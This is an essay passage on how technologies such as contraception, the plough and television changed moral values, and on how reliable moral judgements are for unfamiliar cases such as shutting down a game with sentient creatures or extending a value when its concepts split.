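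In the model, approval lags behind practice only because older women, who grew up under the stricter norm, keep their opinions until they die. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work van de Poel discusses, likewise thought people form their values mainly before adulthood. But lifelong opinions can't easily explain why approval of premarital sex rose from 15% to 45% in 15 years. Roughly a third of American adults in 1983 had come of age since 1968, and nearly all of them would have had to approve to produce the whole rise alone, so some older women must have changed their minds.

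### The plough and women's work

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also use their model to imagine a 15-year-old girl who moves from a country with poor contraception to one with good contraception. She is more likely to have premarital sex than the girls she left behind, but less likely than her new classmates, because her parents raised her for a place where premarital sex was riskier. Another study makes the same kind of comparison with real migrants, and traces a norm back to the use of a farm tool.

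In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that beliefs about women's work come from how people's ancestors farmed. Pulling a plough or controlling the animal that pulls it takes upper-body strength, which gives men an advantage, and is hard to do while looking after small children. Farming with a hoe or digging stick is easier to combine with childcare. In societies that used ploughs, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women in the home, and people came to think of this arrangement as natural.

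*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the idea by matching records of how pre-industrial peoples farmed with modern surveys. Where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now have jobs, own firms or hold political office, and more people have unequal views about gender roles. This could also have happened if societies that already restricted women were quicker to adopt the plough. To check, the paper used differences in climate and soil, which partly determine which crops people can grow. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. Conditions that favoured wheat, barley and rye predicted both plough use in the past and unequal gender norms today.

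The researchers then looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours, but those whose ancestors had used the plough held less equal views of men and women, and the women among them were less likely to work. Their families had kept passing on the norm long after they gave up the plough and emigrated.

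A history of plough farming has a modest effect on women's roles. It accounts for 6% of the variation in women's participation in the labour force, 11% in their ownership of firms and 3% in their participation in politics, according to figures from the study quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024). Alesina and colleagues warn against concluding that only history matters.

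They explain the persistence by treating cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people the effort of working out the best action each time. Such a rule is useful because people can apply it widely without checking whether the original reason still holds. Laws such as those giving women weaker property rights can also entrench it, and so can industries that depend on physical strength. But an office job requires no more upper-body strength than a hoe does, so the reason for the rule is gone. Much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved, people kept applying a rule that had once accompanied something useful. The rule only had to help the households or societies that followed it do better than others, whether or not it served women well.

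### Television in Brazil and India

A norm can last for centuries, but opinions and behaviour sometimes shift within a few years. Brazilian women had 5.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of population control and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) investigated whether television was partly responsible. Most of the country watched the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo, in which 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one.

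Globo reached different areas in different years. Governments had awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the order of arrival had little to do with local birth rates. Once an area received the signal, women there were 6% less likely to give birth in a given year, about the same effect as two more years of schooling. Births hadn't been falling before the signal arrived. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those aged 35 to 44, and it wasn't significant among women under 25, so women apparently stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

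The stories seem to have mattered, as well as access to television. A rival network that imported its programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect on births. In areas that Globo reached, parents were more likely to name children after soap opera characters, and births fell more among women close in age to the heroines. The published version, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), still concludes that the soap operas themselves influenced people's choices. But a 6% reduction is small compared with a national decline of one half.

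It is also unclear whether the viewers' values changed, since the census didn't measure attitudes. The soap operas may have made women want fewer children. They may instead have convinced women who already wanted fewer that a small family could be happy and respectable, or given them an example to use in arguments with their husbands. Each explanation would produce the same birth rates.

In India, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster did have data on attitudes. Their 2009 study used three annual surveys of 2,700 households in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable television between surveys. In the year cable arrived, women in those 21 villages became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to prefer sons. They also had fewer pregnancies and reported more say over their own lives.

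Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's analysis but found the results less impressive on a closer look. Cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. It also didn't change answers to three of the six questions about wife-beating. Cable had its strongest effect on answers to a question about a wife who misused household money, which Jensen and Oster had wrongly described as being about a wife whose family failed to provide the expected jewellery. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant, and cable didn't increase the number of women who rejected beating in every situation. Because the study had little statistical power, Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that even its significant results may be false positives.

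The Indian study is therefore weak evidence that television can change moral attitudes within a year. The Brazilian evidence is much stronger, but it concerns behaviour.

### How technology affects morality

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) identify six ways technology can change moral beliefs and practices. Two affect how people make decisions, three affect their relationships, and one affects how they perceive situations.

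| What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The options people have | Someone with a mobile phone can no longer say that they were out when you called |
| The cost of an action | Anonymous accounts make it safer to be rude, while phone cameras make it riskier to break a religious community's rules |
| Whom people can relate to | A gay teenager in a conservative village can meet others elsewhere, and people may form attachments to robots |
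| What people expect of each other | Email creates an expectation of quick replies, and some countries now restrict messages to staff after hours |
| Who has power over whom | Car buyers who can compare prices online face fewer tricks from salespeople |
| What people notice | Ultrasound lets parents see a foetus as a separate being |

Not all of these cases involve a change in values, at least at first. The car salespeople became more honest because lying stopped working. But people may grow to value a practice they adopted for convenience, or come to see it as a duty. Washing machines and other appliances freed time for women to take paid work, and in some places people then began to think that a woman without a job wasn't doing her share.

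One technology can also affect values in several ways at once, and its effects can spread. As contraception made sex outside marriage acceptable, some unmarried couples began having sex and had children by accident. Births outside marriage then became more common, even though contraception prevents births, and they too lost much of their stigma.

These mechanisms are easier to use for explaining a change than for predicting one. Ultrasound probably strengthened the views of people who already regarded a foetus as a child, while others who saw the same pictures came to regard it as a patient whose suffering they might prevent by ending the pregnancy. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that a technology's effect also depends on moral concepts, such as reproductive autonomy, that take shape along with it. Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and van de Poel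 argue that new technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people uncertain about what is right. While that uncertainty lasts, there may be no settled new value to predict.

### Morris on energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the amount of energy a society captures largely determines which kinds of society can succeed, and that these in turn determine which values people hold. Foragers move around and own little, so they tend to dislike inequalities of wealth and power. Farming societies need people to accept rulers, landowners and the authority of men over women, and farmers mostly came to regard these hierarchies as right. Industrial societies do better with mobile, educated workers and large markets, and their members reject political inequality and inequality between the sexes but tolerate a good deal of inequality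 in wealth.

The book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that the slogan is ideological, because it makes a society's dominant values look necessary when they may mainly serve the people in charge. Ancient Athens, a farming society whose citizens governed themselves, fits Morris's argument poorly. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, thinks that such broad categories leave out what life was like for the people in them. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the energy supply collapsed.

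The most important objection here comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who distinguishes the values people hold from those worth holding. She doubts that people could go on believing in their values if they thought these existed only to keep society running. A farmer who learned that he believed in the king's authority because farming societies need kings might well stop believing in it. Van de Poel considers it an open question whether people would give up their values on learning this. If some would, Morris's pattern might hold only as long as few people know about it.

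In their plough study, Alesina and colleagues point out that cereals that benefit from ploughing have similar yields to those that don't, and can support similar population densities. Societies that captured about the same amount of energy could therefore end up with different beliefs about women. Morris may be right about the broad differences between foragers, farmers and industrial workers, but that is little help in predicting what will happen to a particular value over the next 20 years. Van de Poel doubts that there are any general laws of value change, and recommends looking for mechanisms that recur across cases.

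### Did people at the time see the changes coming?

In 1974 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, warned a US congressional committee that a baby conceived in a laboratory would cause political and moral uproar around the world. Public opinion seemed to support him. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans had said that producing babies this way would be against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, a Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and fewer than 30% opposed it. Just over half said they would be willing to use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

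The two polls asked different questions, and Gallup's mentioned that IVF lets a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have. But even if opinion changed as much as these figures suggest, people's values may not have. Critics had feared that the children would be deformed, but Louise Brown was healthy, and most people already thought it good for married couples to have children. People also still disagreed about the moral status of embryos after more than 45 years of IVF. In 2024, Gallup found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying the spare embryos that it often produces.

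Other predictions were wrong in different ways. Brazil's military government promoted Globo to unify the country, and it also wanted more people living in remote areas to secure the borders. But Globo's programmes led people to have fewer children. In the Netherlands, doctors had good reason to expect the pill to reduce abortions, but the abortion rate hardly changed. Once people thought of pregnancy as something they could plan, they became less willing to accept an unplanned one.

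Critics of contraception made better predictions. In 1968 Pope Paul VI warned that it would encourage infidelity and a general lowering of moral standards. Sexual norms did loosen, but by then 40% of American women were already having premarital sex by age 19, so he was partly describing a change in progress. He also expected people to see the result as a decline, but most came to approve of it.

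Nobody seems to have collected such predictions systematically, and people tend to remember the striking ones. In these few cases, observers sometimes correctly predicted which behaviour would become more common, but they were worse at predicting side effects and how people would feel about the new behaviour after getting used to it.

### Does later approval vindicate a change?

Most people who live after a moral change think it was for the better. Their approval doesn't settle whether it was, because although they have experience of the new way of life that earlier critics lacked, the change also shaped them. Someone who grew up without any stigma on premarital sex will naturally see little reason for the stigma, while their great-grandparents, who grew up with it, saw little reason to drop it.

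People's approval of a value isn't enough to justify it, because nearly any value could be justified that way. People in plough-farming societies mostly approved of keeping women at home, and many of their descendants approve of equality. The two groups can't both be right about what women should be free to do. For the same reason, an earlier generation's disapproval doesn't show that a later generation is wrong.

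Van de Poel separates explaining a value change from judging it, and allows for four judgements: progress, regress, neutral change, or uncertainty. Two people can agree about how the pill affected Dutch morals but disagree about whether the effect was good. He also suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that a change is justified when it results from relevant new information or experience.

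The acceptance of IVF does fairly well by this test. Many early critics worried about the children's health, so by their own standards they had a reason to change their minds when the children turned out healthy. Someone who objected because IVF destroys embryos has learned nothing that answers the objection, and the popularity of IVF shouldn't persuade them. The acceptance of premarital sex is a more mixed case. Better contraception reduced the harm to unmarried mothers and their children, which was one of the main reasons for the old norm. Other people thought sex belonged in marriage whatever its consequences, and their view declined mostly because their children didn't share it.

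The best judges are people who have known both ways of life as adults, such as women who married before contraception was reliable and lived long enough to see their daughters use it. They may also have adapted to the new norm, but they can at least say what they miss. We should also ask whether the people harmed by a change are among those who approve of it. In Paris in the 1810s, after new laws made it easier for men to disown their children and for mothers to abandon them, about 40% of births were outside marriage. Of the children abandoned in 1820, 78% died, according to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues. A survey of adults who had got used to these arrangements would have left out the abandoned children, who were harmed most.

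### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks recent changes in values deserve suspicion. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other essays, he argues that cultures used to stay well adapted because there were many of them and those with harmful norms died out. A village that adopted a bad norm might lose its people to famine, disease or conquest, while its neighbours carried on with better ones. Today there are far fewer separate cultures, and they are rich, peaceful and increasingly alike. They also change their norms much faster, often because activists persuade people to. Hanson compares this to a species whose genes keep mutating after natural selection has stopped removing harmful mutations. Most random changes to a complicated system make it worse, so he expects cultures to drift toward norms that don't work, and he regards low birth rates as the clearest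 sign that they already have.

Hanson uses survival as his standard. But a norm can spread because it helps a society conquer its neighbours or raise more soldiers, and people may have good reason to be glad when it disappears. Small families are a failure by this standard, though often not by the parents' own. Hanson can reply that a culture which doesn't reproduce itself will eventually lose everything else its members value, because more fertile groups with other values will replace it. This is a serious reply, but it depends on birth rates staying low for generations and on the children of fertile groups keeping their parents' values.

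The evidence also suggests that values don't change at random just because selection is weak. In the model of premarital sex, parents relaxed a norm as the danger behind it receded, without any society having to die out. People can change a norm because they notice that it has stopped being useful or because someone gives them a good argument against it. But such correction works best when the harm is quick and visible, as it was when parents could see what happened to unmarried mothers they knew. If a norm does its damage over 50 years, people may not connect the damage to the norm, and selection among cultures may have been the only thing that would have removed it.

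Hanson's argument about variety is stronger. When many cultures try different norms, people can compare the results, even if none of the cultures dies out. If everyone adopts the same norm at about the same time, a mistake is harder to detect because there is no group with a different norm to compare against.

### What history can say about faster change

Past cases support some conditional forecasts. If people obey a norm mainly because breaking it is dangerous or expensive, and a technology changes that, they will probably start breaking the norm first and approve of doing so later. If many people already reject the norm in private, the change may be fast. Norms that children learn early, and that laws and industries reinforce, can persist long after their original purpose has gone. For example, Rohin Shah imagined voters who could copy themselves. Copying would make elections easy to win,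 so we should expect some people to exploit "one person, one vote" while still professing to believe in it, and others to demand a limit on copies. We can't tell from the historical cases which rule people would eventually consider fair.

The forecasts are also less reliable when change is faster than in the cases they are based on. Contraception improved over a century, and the model of its effects assumes that parents know what risks their daughters will face. If the same improvement had taken ten years, parents would have taught their children norms that were outdated by the time the children were 18. Every teenager would have been in the position of the girl who moved abroad at 15, but without local classmates who had grown up with the new conditions. Values that shift mainly as one generation replaces another would have had no time to adjust, so adults would have had to change their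 minds or live with norms that no longer suited their circumstances.

The effects of a technology that reaches everyone within months would also be harder to measure, because researchers couldn't compare people who have it with people who don't. La Ferrara and colleagues could measure the effect of Globo because it reached some areas years before others, and the Indian study compared villages that had just got cable with villages that hadn't. Governments or companies could make such comparisons possible by introducing the technology in some places before others and recording people's attitudes beforehand. They would have to ask about private opinions and expected consequences as well as behaviour, because by the time people approve of what they already do, they may no longer remember what they used to think.

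## Testing moral judgement on unfamiliar cases

History can't show how people will judge a technology unlike any earlier one, but people can judge a situation from a description before it arises. Philosophers have long used invented cases in this way, and psychologists now study people's answers. If people learned to judge from ordinary cases, though, their answers may be least reliable for unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that most need judging in advance.

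### Where moral views part

Nearly all moral views condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, argues that these views agree because people learned all of them from the same ordinary cases, and that they disagree outside those cases.

Alexander's first example is happiness. In surveys, Scandinavian countries rank highest on how people rate their lives, Latin American countries on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. "Happiness" is still a useful word because these things usually go together. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and a child learns the word from examples like these. But the examples don't settle whether happiness is mostly satisfaction or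 mostly positive emotion, so two people can learn different meanings without noticing. They agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and discover their disagreement only when asked to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

Moral views can also agree in familiar cases and diverge in unfamiliar ones. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, give to charity because it helps people. Religious believers may give because God wants them to, and others because their moral rules make it a duty. In Alexander's exaggerated examples of each view taken to its extreme, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the follower of rules becomes a libertarian. He compares the views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. A passenger travelling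 between those stations can take any of them, but after West Oakland the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

### Extreme options and broken correlations

The essay's title refers to a statistical fact. Arm strength and grip strength correlate strongly, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. To see how much this matters for values, suppose that pleasure and meaning have a correlation of 0.9 across all the ways of life people know, and that both follow a bell curve. If we measure each in standard deviations above the average, a life with pleasure p has an expected meaning of

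E(meaning) = 0.9 × p,

with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. A life 10 up on pleasure should therefore be about 9 up on meaning, and almost certainly between 8 and 10.

Someone who values the two equally could do slightly better by not choosing on pleasure alone. Among equally rare lives, the best for this person has about 9.75 of each, for a total of 19.5 instead of 19, a difference of less than 3%.

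Now suppose that a new drug produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain. Among the lives it makes possible, pleasure may not correlate with meaning. We should then expect a life 10 above average on pleasure to be 0 × 10 = 0 above average on meaning. If the drug also takes up time that people used to spend on friends and work, the correlation could be negative. With a correlation of −0.5, we should expect the same life to be 5 below average on meaning.

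Extremity and a broken correlation are therefore different failures. One person might rank lives by pleasure and another by meaning. While pleasure and meaning are correlated, the first prefers a life that scores 10 for pleasure and 9 for meaning, and the second prefers one that scores 9 and 10. Each would be nearly as happy with the other's choice. Once the correlation breaks, their favourites may score 10 and 0, and 0 and 10, so each regards the other's choice as no better than an ordinary life. The correlation can break without anything extreme, as when a mild drug adds a little pleasure and no meaning.

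Extreme cases do make it harder to foresee when a correlation will break. People know the correlation from lives within about three standard deviations of the average, and it may not continue in the same straight line to 10. People may also be too ready to assume that it will. In 1997 the psychologists Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel taught people a numerical relationship using examples from the middle of a range, then asked about values beyond those examples. People continued the trend in roughly a straight line, even when the true relationship was curved. Someone imagining a future with far more pleasure may likewise assume that everything that used to come with pleasure will increase too.

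Alexander doubts that the statistical picture fits morality. People with very strong arms still have fairly strong grips, but a religious believer would see a universe converted into euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination, not as the second-best outcome. That sounds more like the correlation breaking down than like an extreme case of it. Alexander also finds that his own intuitions draw on several moral principles at once. Utilitarianism gives him acceptable advice as long as creating and destroying people is difficult. If it became easy, he would have to choose between a version that requires creating as many people as possible and one that requires creating none, and both seem awful to him.

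One reader objected that if Alexander had no settled moral view about such cases, he would feel indifferent, not horrified. Another replied that an instinctive reaction isn't yet a moral judgement. People often react more strongly to the killing of cute animals, for example, and decide on reflection that cuteness shouldn't count. A person can therefore feel strongly about both options and still have no considered judgement about which is worse.

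### Machery on unusual cases

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks philosophers should mostly stop relying on invented cases. He summarizes his reasons in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, which shares its title with his 2017 book. In most cases researchers have tested, people's answers vary with their background or with how the case is presented. These effects are rarely very large, but they can add up. Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it is one of the exceptions.

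He thinks people are pretty good at telling right from wrong in usual circumstances. He suggests that philosophical cases cause trouble because they are unusual, because they separate features that normally go together, and because the irrelevant details of the story are hard to distinguish from its point.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, replies that unusual cases can be very easy to judge. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but anyone can say whether an imaginary one is running. Machery answers that the colour isn't relevant to the question. Cappelen then imagines a room with two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, into which seven more orange ones walk. The colour is certainly relevant to how many orange elephants are now in the room, and people easily answer eight. Unless Machery can explain what makes a feature relevant, we can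 conclude little from the fact that a case is unusual.

Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, defend a famous kind of case about knowledge. In one such case, Paul Jones's wife Mary is late home, so he phones a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones is a patient there. That patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul correctly believes that his wife is in hospital, and he has a good reason to believe it. In a survey across 23 countries, between 70% and 90% of people in each said that he doesn't *know* it.

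Hawke and Schoonen explain this agreement by splitting the case into two ordinary judgements. One is that Paul learned nothing about his wife from a hospital that had no information about her, and people deal with such mix-ups all the time. The other is that his wife is in hospital, which is easy to see. The combination is rare, but combining them changes neither judgement. Some cases of this type produce less agreement. In one study, 85% of people said that Paul lacked knowledge, but only 63% said the same of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

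These replies show that a case's unusualness alone is a poor reason to distrust judgements about it. They do less to answer Machery's worry about features that normally go together, at least in ethics. Judging the parts of a case separately works only if the judgement about one part doesn't depend on the rest. Paul's ignorance is the same wherever his wife is, but whether it is wrong to destroy a copy of something may depend entirely on whether other copies exist.

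### Greene on intuition and deliberate reasoning

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, which are fast and usually good enough, but work well only where evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error. In a 2014 paper, Greene argued that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well on problems for which none of these had prepared people. He argued that people should rely more on the manual mode for those problems, meaning deliberate reasoning, which is slower but more flexible.

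Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, sets out Greene's argument about how people should judge unfamiliar moral problems. Brain scans suggest that emotional reactions tend to produce judgements about rules and rights, while deliberate reasoning tends to produce judgements about overall consequences. If unfamiliar problems call for deliberate reasoning, people should lean toward judging them by their consequences.

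Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, illustrates how learned values can go wrong with the example of a hungry rat that learns to press a lever for food. Researchers take the rat away, feed it until it is full, and put it back. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, because it has learned to value the action itself. A rat that pressed only to get food would stop. Greene thinks much moral intuition works like the habit of the rat that keeps pressing. To learn good intuitions, people need a representative set of cases and feedback that matches what they care about.

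His main example is the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say pushing him is wrong, although most would pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person. In ordinary life, violently shoving someone nearly always has bad results, so people learn to recoil from it. In the footbridge case the shove has the best result available, but people still recoil because the feeling is attached to the action. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, people similarly disliked hammering on someone's trouser leg even though they knew it contained only a plastic pipe.

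Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives intuition more credit. A mere habit of recoiling should fade, just as someone whose cellar light has been broken for weeks eventually stops reaching for the switch. Yet philosophers who have thought about the footbridge case for years still feel that pushing is worse than pulling the lever. Railton suggests that this feeling comes from a flexible, largely unconscious model of people and what their actions lead to. He also asked 42 students whether they would shove a large man into a suicide bomber running toward a crowded bus, which would kill both men but save the passengers, and 70% said they would. This was an informal class poll, and the bus and footbridge cases differ in many ways, but the result suggests that people aren't simply reacting to a shove.

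The philosophers' persistence is weaker evidence. They have mostly imagined the footbridge, so they haven't repeatedly experienced shoves that help, which might weaken a habit. Greene adds that even an unconscious model is hard to correct on the spot. If a new grammatical rule took effect tomorrow, sentences that followed it would still sound wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that a sophisticated learning process doesn't entitle philosophers to rely on an intuition without giving some reason to trust it.

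A different objection is that "unfamiliar" has no workable definition. Dale points out that Greene treats learning to drive as unfamiliar but counts the fear of guns as something people inherit from their culture. But learner drivers have inherited much from their culture too, since they have ridden in cars and played with toy ones. Almost every decision is also new in some detail.

Dale is right that there is no sharp line, but Greene's argument doesn't need one. We can ask which connection a reaction depends on, and whether the new case preserves it. Recoiling from a shove depends on the connection between shoving people and doing more harm than good. The footbridge case reverses that connection, because the shove saves more people than it kills. Counting elephants doesn't depend on their colour, so we can count orange ones just as well. This also partly explains what Machery meant by "germane".

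Greene prefers deliberate reasoning, which people can use to work out which action leads to a goal, but they still have to choose the goal. Greene says that a principle such as "more happiness is better" isn't tied to particular actions, so it avoids the weakness of habits. But people came to accept that principle in a world where happiness usually came with friendship, achievement and knowledge. Alexander's rats on heroin satisfy the principle without any of these. Greene himself imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison. The rat will poison itself whether it acts from habit or plans its route to the food. People can use reasoning to correct a misjudgement about the results of a shove, but they can't find out through reasoning alone whether happiness is all they wanted.

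### Experiments on order, wording and numbers

Professional philosophers' experience with difficult cases does not seem to make their moral judgement reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested philosophers on trolley cases and on a puzzle about a disease outbreak that describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. The order of the cases and the wording substantially affected their answers, and they were no less susceptible than other academics. Requiring some participants to wait before answering, and encouraging them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, did not reduce these effects.

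An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports that even high levels of academic expertise didn't appear to reduce these effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other research has since confirmed the findings. Philosophers know trolley cases well as stories, but they have never acted in one and seen the result, so repeated study doesn't give them the feedback that would train a better intuition.

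Large numbers cause a different kind of error. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have been offering what they usually give to a good cause, which would be a sensible way to manage a budget. But a government can't use their answers to judge whether saving 200,000 birds is worth more than saving 2,000.

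In experiments published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred populations with more total well-being and also those with higher average well-being. The preference for a higher average even led people to judge it better to add suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than those already there. An average is a reasonable guide when membership is fixed, as when a teacher compares the same class in two different years, but it can mislead when the choice determines how many people exist.

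People's preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. So reflection changed judgements about populations but didn't protect philosophers from the effects of order and wording. One explanation is that people can find their error in the population question by thinking about who would be suffering. But they can't tell from a trolley case that reading another case first would have changed their answer.

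### Shutting down a game with sentient creatures

Wei Dai's computer game with seemingly sentient creatures is a good test because it separates features of killing that almost always go together. Killing a person permanently ends their experience, destroys everything they knew, and removes someone who existed only once. Dai's versions of the question omit some of these features.

| What the player does | What usually comes with killing but is missing or in doubt |
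|---|---|
| Saves the game, then shuts it down | Permanence, if the player means to resume it |
| Saves it but never means to resume it | Permanence in principle, though not in practice |
| Shuts it down without saving, but can recreate the creatures from a random seed | The loss of what made them who they were |
| Shuts it down while identical creatures live on in other copies elsewhere | The loss of the only such individuals |
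| Shuts down one of two identical copies on the same computer | Perhaps the loss of any experience that isn't also happening in the other copy |

The player's horror of killing may also conflict with a habit of quitting games at bedtime, which formed on games that contained nobody. The feeling that clicking "quit" is harmless, like the feeling that pushing someone off a bridge is terrible, is a response to the action and may not match the result.

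Someone in the discussion tried to answer Dai with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge and perspectives. Under this principle, the player shouldn't simply shut the game down, but may save it and then shut it down if there is some chance of resuming it. The principle also allows the player to delete identical copies when the resources are needed for something else.

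Dai replied by imagining two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Since it never had access to the other's knowledge, it would lose nothing irreplaceable, and the principle seems to allow it. In another version, the first creature can read the mind of the second, which is suffering terribly with no end in sight. The principle now seems to favour keeping the second creature alive as a source of unique experiences, despite its suffering. The defender answered that the principle was meant for real-life situations, not all imaginable ones.

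Dai's counterexamples are strange too, but the intuitions they rely on are ordinary judgements that killing someone for a small reward is wrong and that endless agony is bad for whoever feels it. Hawke and Schoonen's method works here, because computers and isolation don't change either judgement. It fails for the identical copies because people have no ordinary judgement about whether a second, exactly similar stream of experience adds anything, and the question of how many creatures there are may not have one answer. Dai thought it was probably all right to shut down the original game only if the creatures faced more bad experiences than good ones, and was very unsure even of that.

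### Reflection or gut feeling as the safer check

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter disagreed, arguing that reflection leads people in different directions and is dangerous, while instinct keeps them safe. In the commenter's example, someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied with the example of the game.

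Each side has picked a case that suits it. Mass killing is new only in scale. The gut feeling against it comes from long experience of what killing does, whereas the theory depends on a forecast about a society nobody has seen. In the game, no relevant experience supports the gut feeling. The safer check is whichever of the two, gut feeling or theory, rests on something familiar, and that can differ from one part of a question to another.

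Reflection has another weakness when it relies on gut feelings as evidence, because, as Greene points out, thinking for longer doesn't automatically remove the bad ones. Someone who weighs a good intuition against a bad one may settle on a compromise, or follow the bad one if it is stronger. Reflection helps most when people know something about how an intuition might go wrong, like the player who realizes why quitting a game feels harmless.

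Gut feelings and theories also fail in different ways. A gut feeling of horror is at least some evidence that an action resembles something that used to be harmful. The absence of horror is much weaker evidence that an unfamiliar action is safe, because people never had a chance to learn to fear it. A theory can give a reason to worry about an action that provokes no feeling, such as deleting a file that contains a mind. It therefore makes sense to let either one pause a drastic action, unless pausing is itself drastic. It might be in the case of the game, since leaving it running could prolong the creatures' suffering.

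### Tests for an untrustworthy verdict

An easy test is to ask the same questions in a different order. Someone who first agrees that deleting one of two identical copies is harmless may become more willing to delete the only copy than someone who was asked about the only copy first. It is better to give the two orders to different groups, because people who have seen one order can't answer the other afresh. If the groups disagree, neither answer is a safe basis for action. Describing the same outcome in different words serves the same purpose.

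Another test is to change the numbers. If someone worries no more about a game with a billion creatures than about one with a thousand, their worry doesn't reflect how much is at stake, though they may still be right that something is at stake. Changing details that shouldn't matter can reveal other problems. For example, a player might protect creatures that look like kittens but not creatures with the same minds that look like beetles.

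We can find out what a verdict on an unfamiliar case depends on by adding back the missing features of familiar cases one at a time. For example, someone might think it is fine to shut down a saved game with creatures in it, then change their mind on hearing that nobody will ever reopen it. Their verdict depended on the creatures coming back, so it doesn't apply to a company that archives a million such games and forgets them. Someone who can't say which feature matters, or who finds every available answer horrible, probably has a strong reaction but no judgement yet.

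A verdict can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, because people who learned from the same cases may share the same mistake. Answers from people with different backgrounds are therefore more useful than further answers from the same group. The opposite of a failed verdict may also fail. In Dai's game, "don't torment creatures that can suffer" should pass every change of order, wording and number, but "deleting an exact duplicate harms nobody" and "deleting an exact duplicate is murder" will probably both fail.

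## Extending a value when its concepts stop applying

People disagree about whether deleting an exact duplicate of a person is murder, partly because it is unclear what "person" and "death" mean once there are duplicates. Many values depend on such concepts. A rule against killing depends on what counts as death, and a rule against using people without their consent depends on whose consent is needed. When a new environment separates features that a concept used to group together, someone has to decide which of them the value was about.

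### Model splintering

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes *model splintering* as the breakdown of the concepts on which a goal was built. Some old concepts have a single successor, as mass did when relativity replaced Newton's physics, while others have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, split into the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Splintering also varies in degree. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but a change in basic physics can leave it unclear how to extend the old concepts.

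Armstrong's 2026 formulation starts from the features that an agent uses to model its environment and the probabilities of their various combinations. The agent's goals refer to these features, not directly to the underlying reality. If the agent adopts a model with different features, it has to restate its goals. A restatement should agree with the old goal in the old situations and be reasonably simple. The goal splinters if no restatement meets both conditions, or if several do but disagree about situations that can now arise.

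The rule "one person, one vote" could be restated as "one vote for each living adult who was born" or as "one vote for each adult mind". These versions have given the same result in every election so far, but they would give different results for software copies of a voter, who have minds but were never born. New features don't always create such a conflict. Nobody had to rethink elections when the discovery of blood groups gave people a new way to classify voters.

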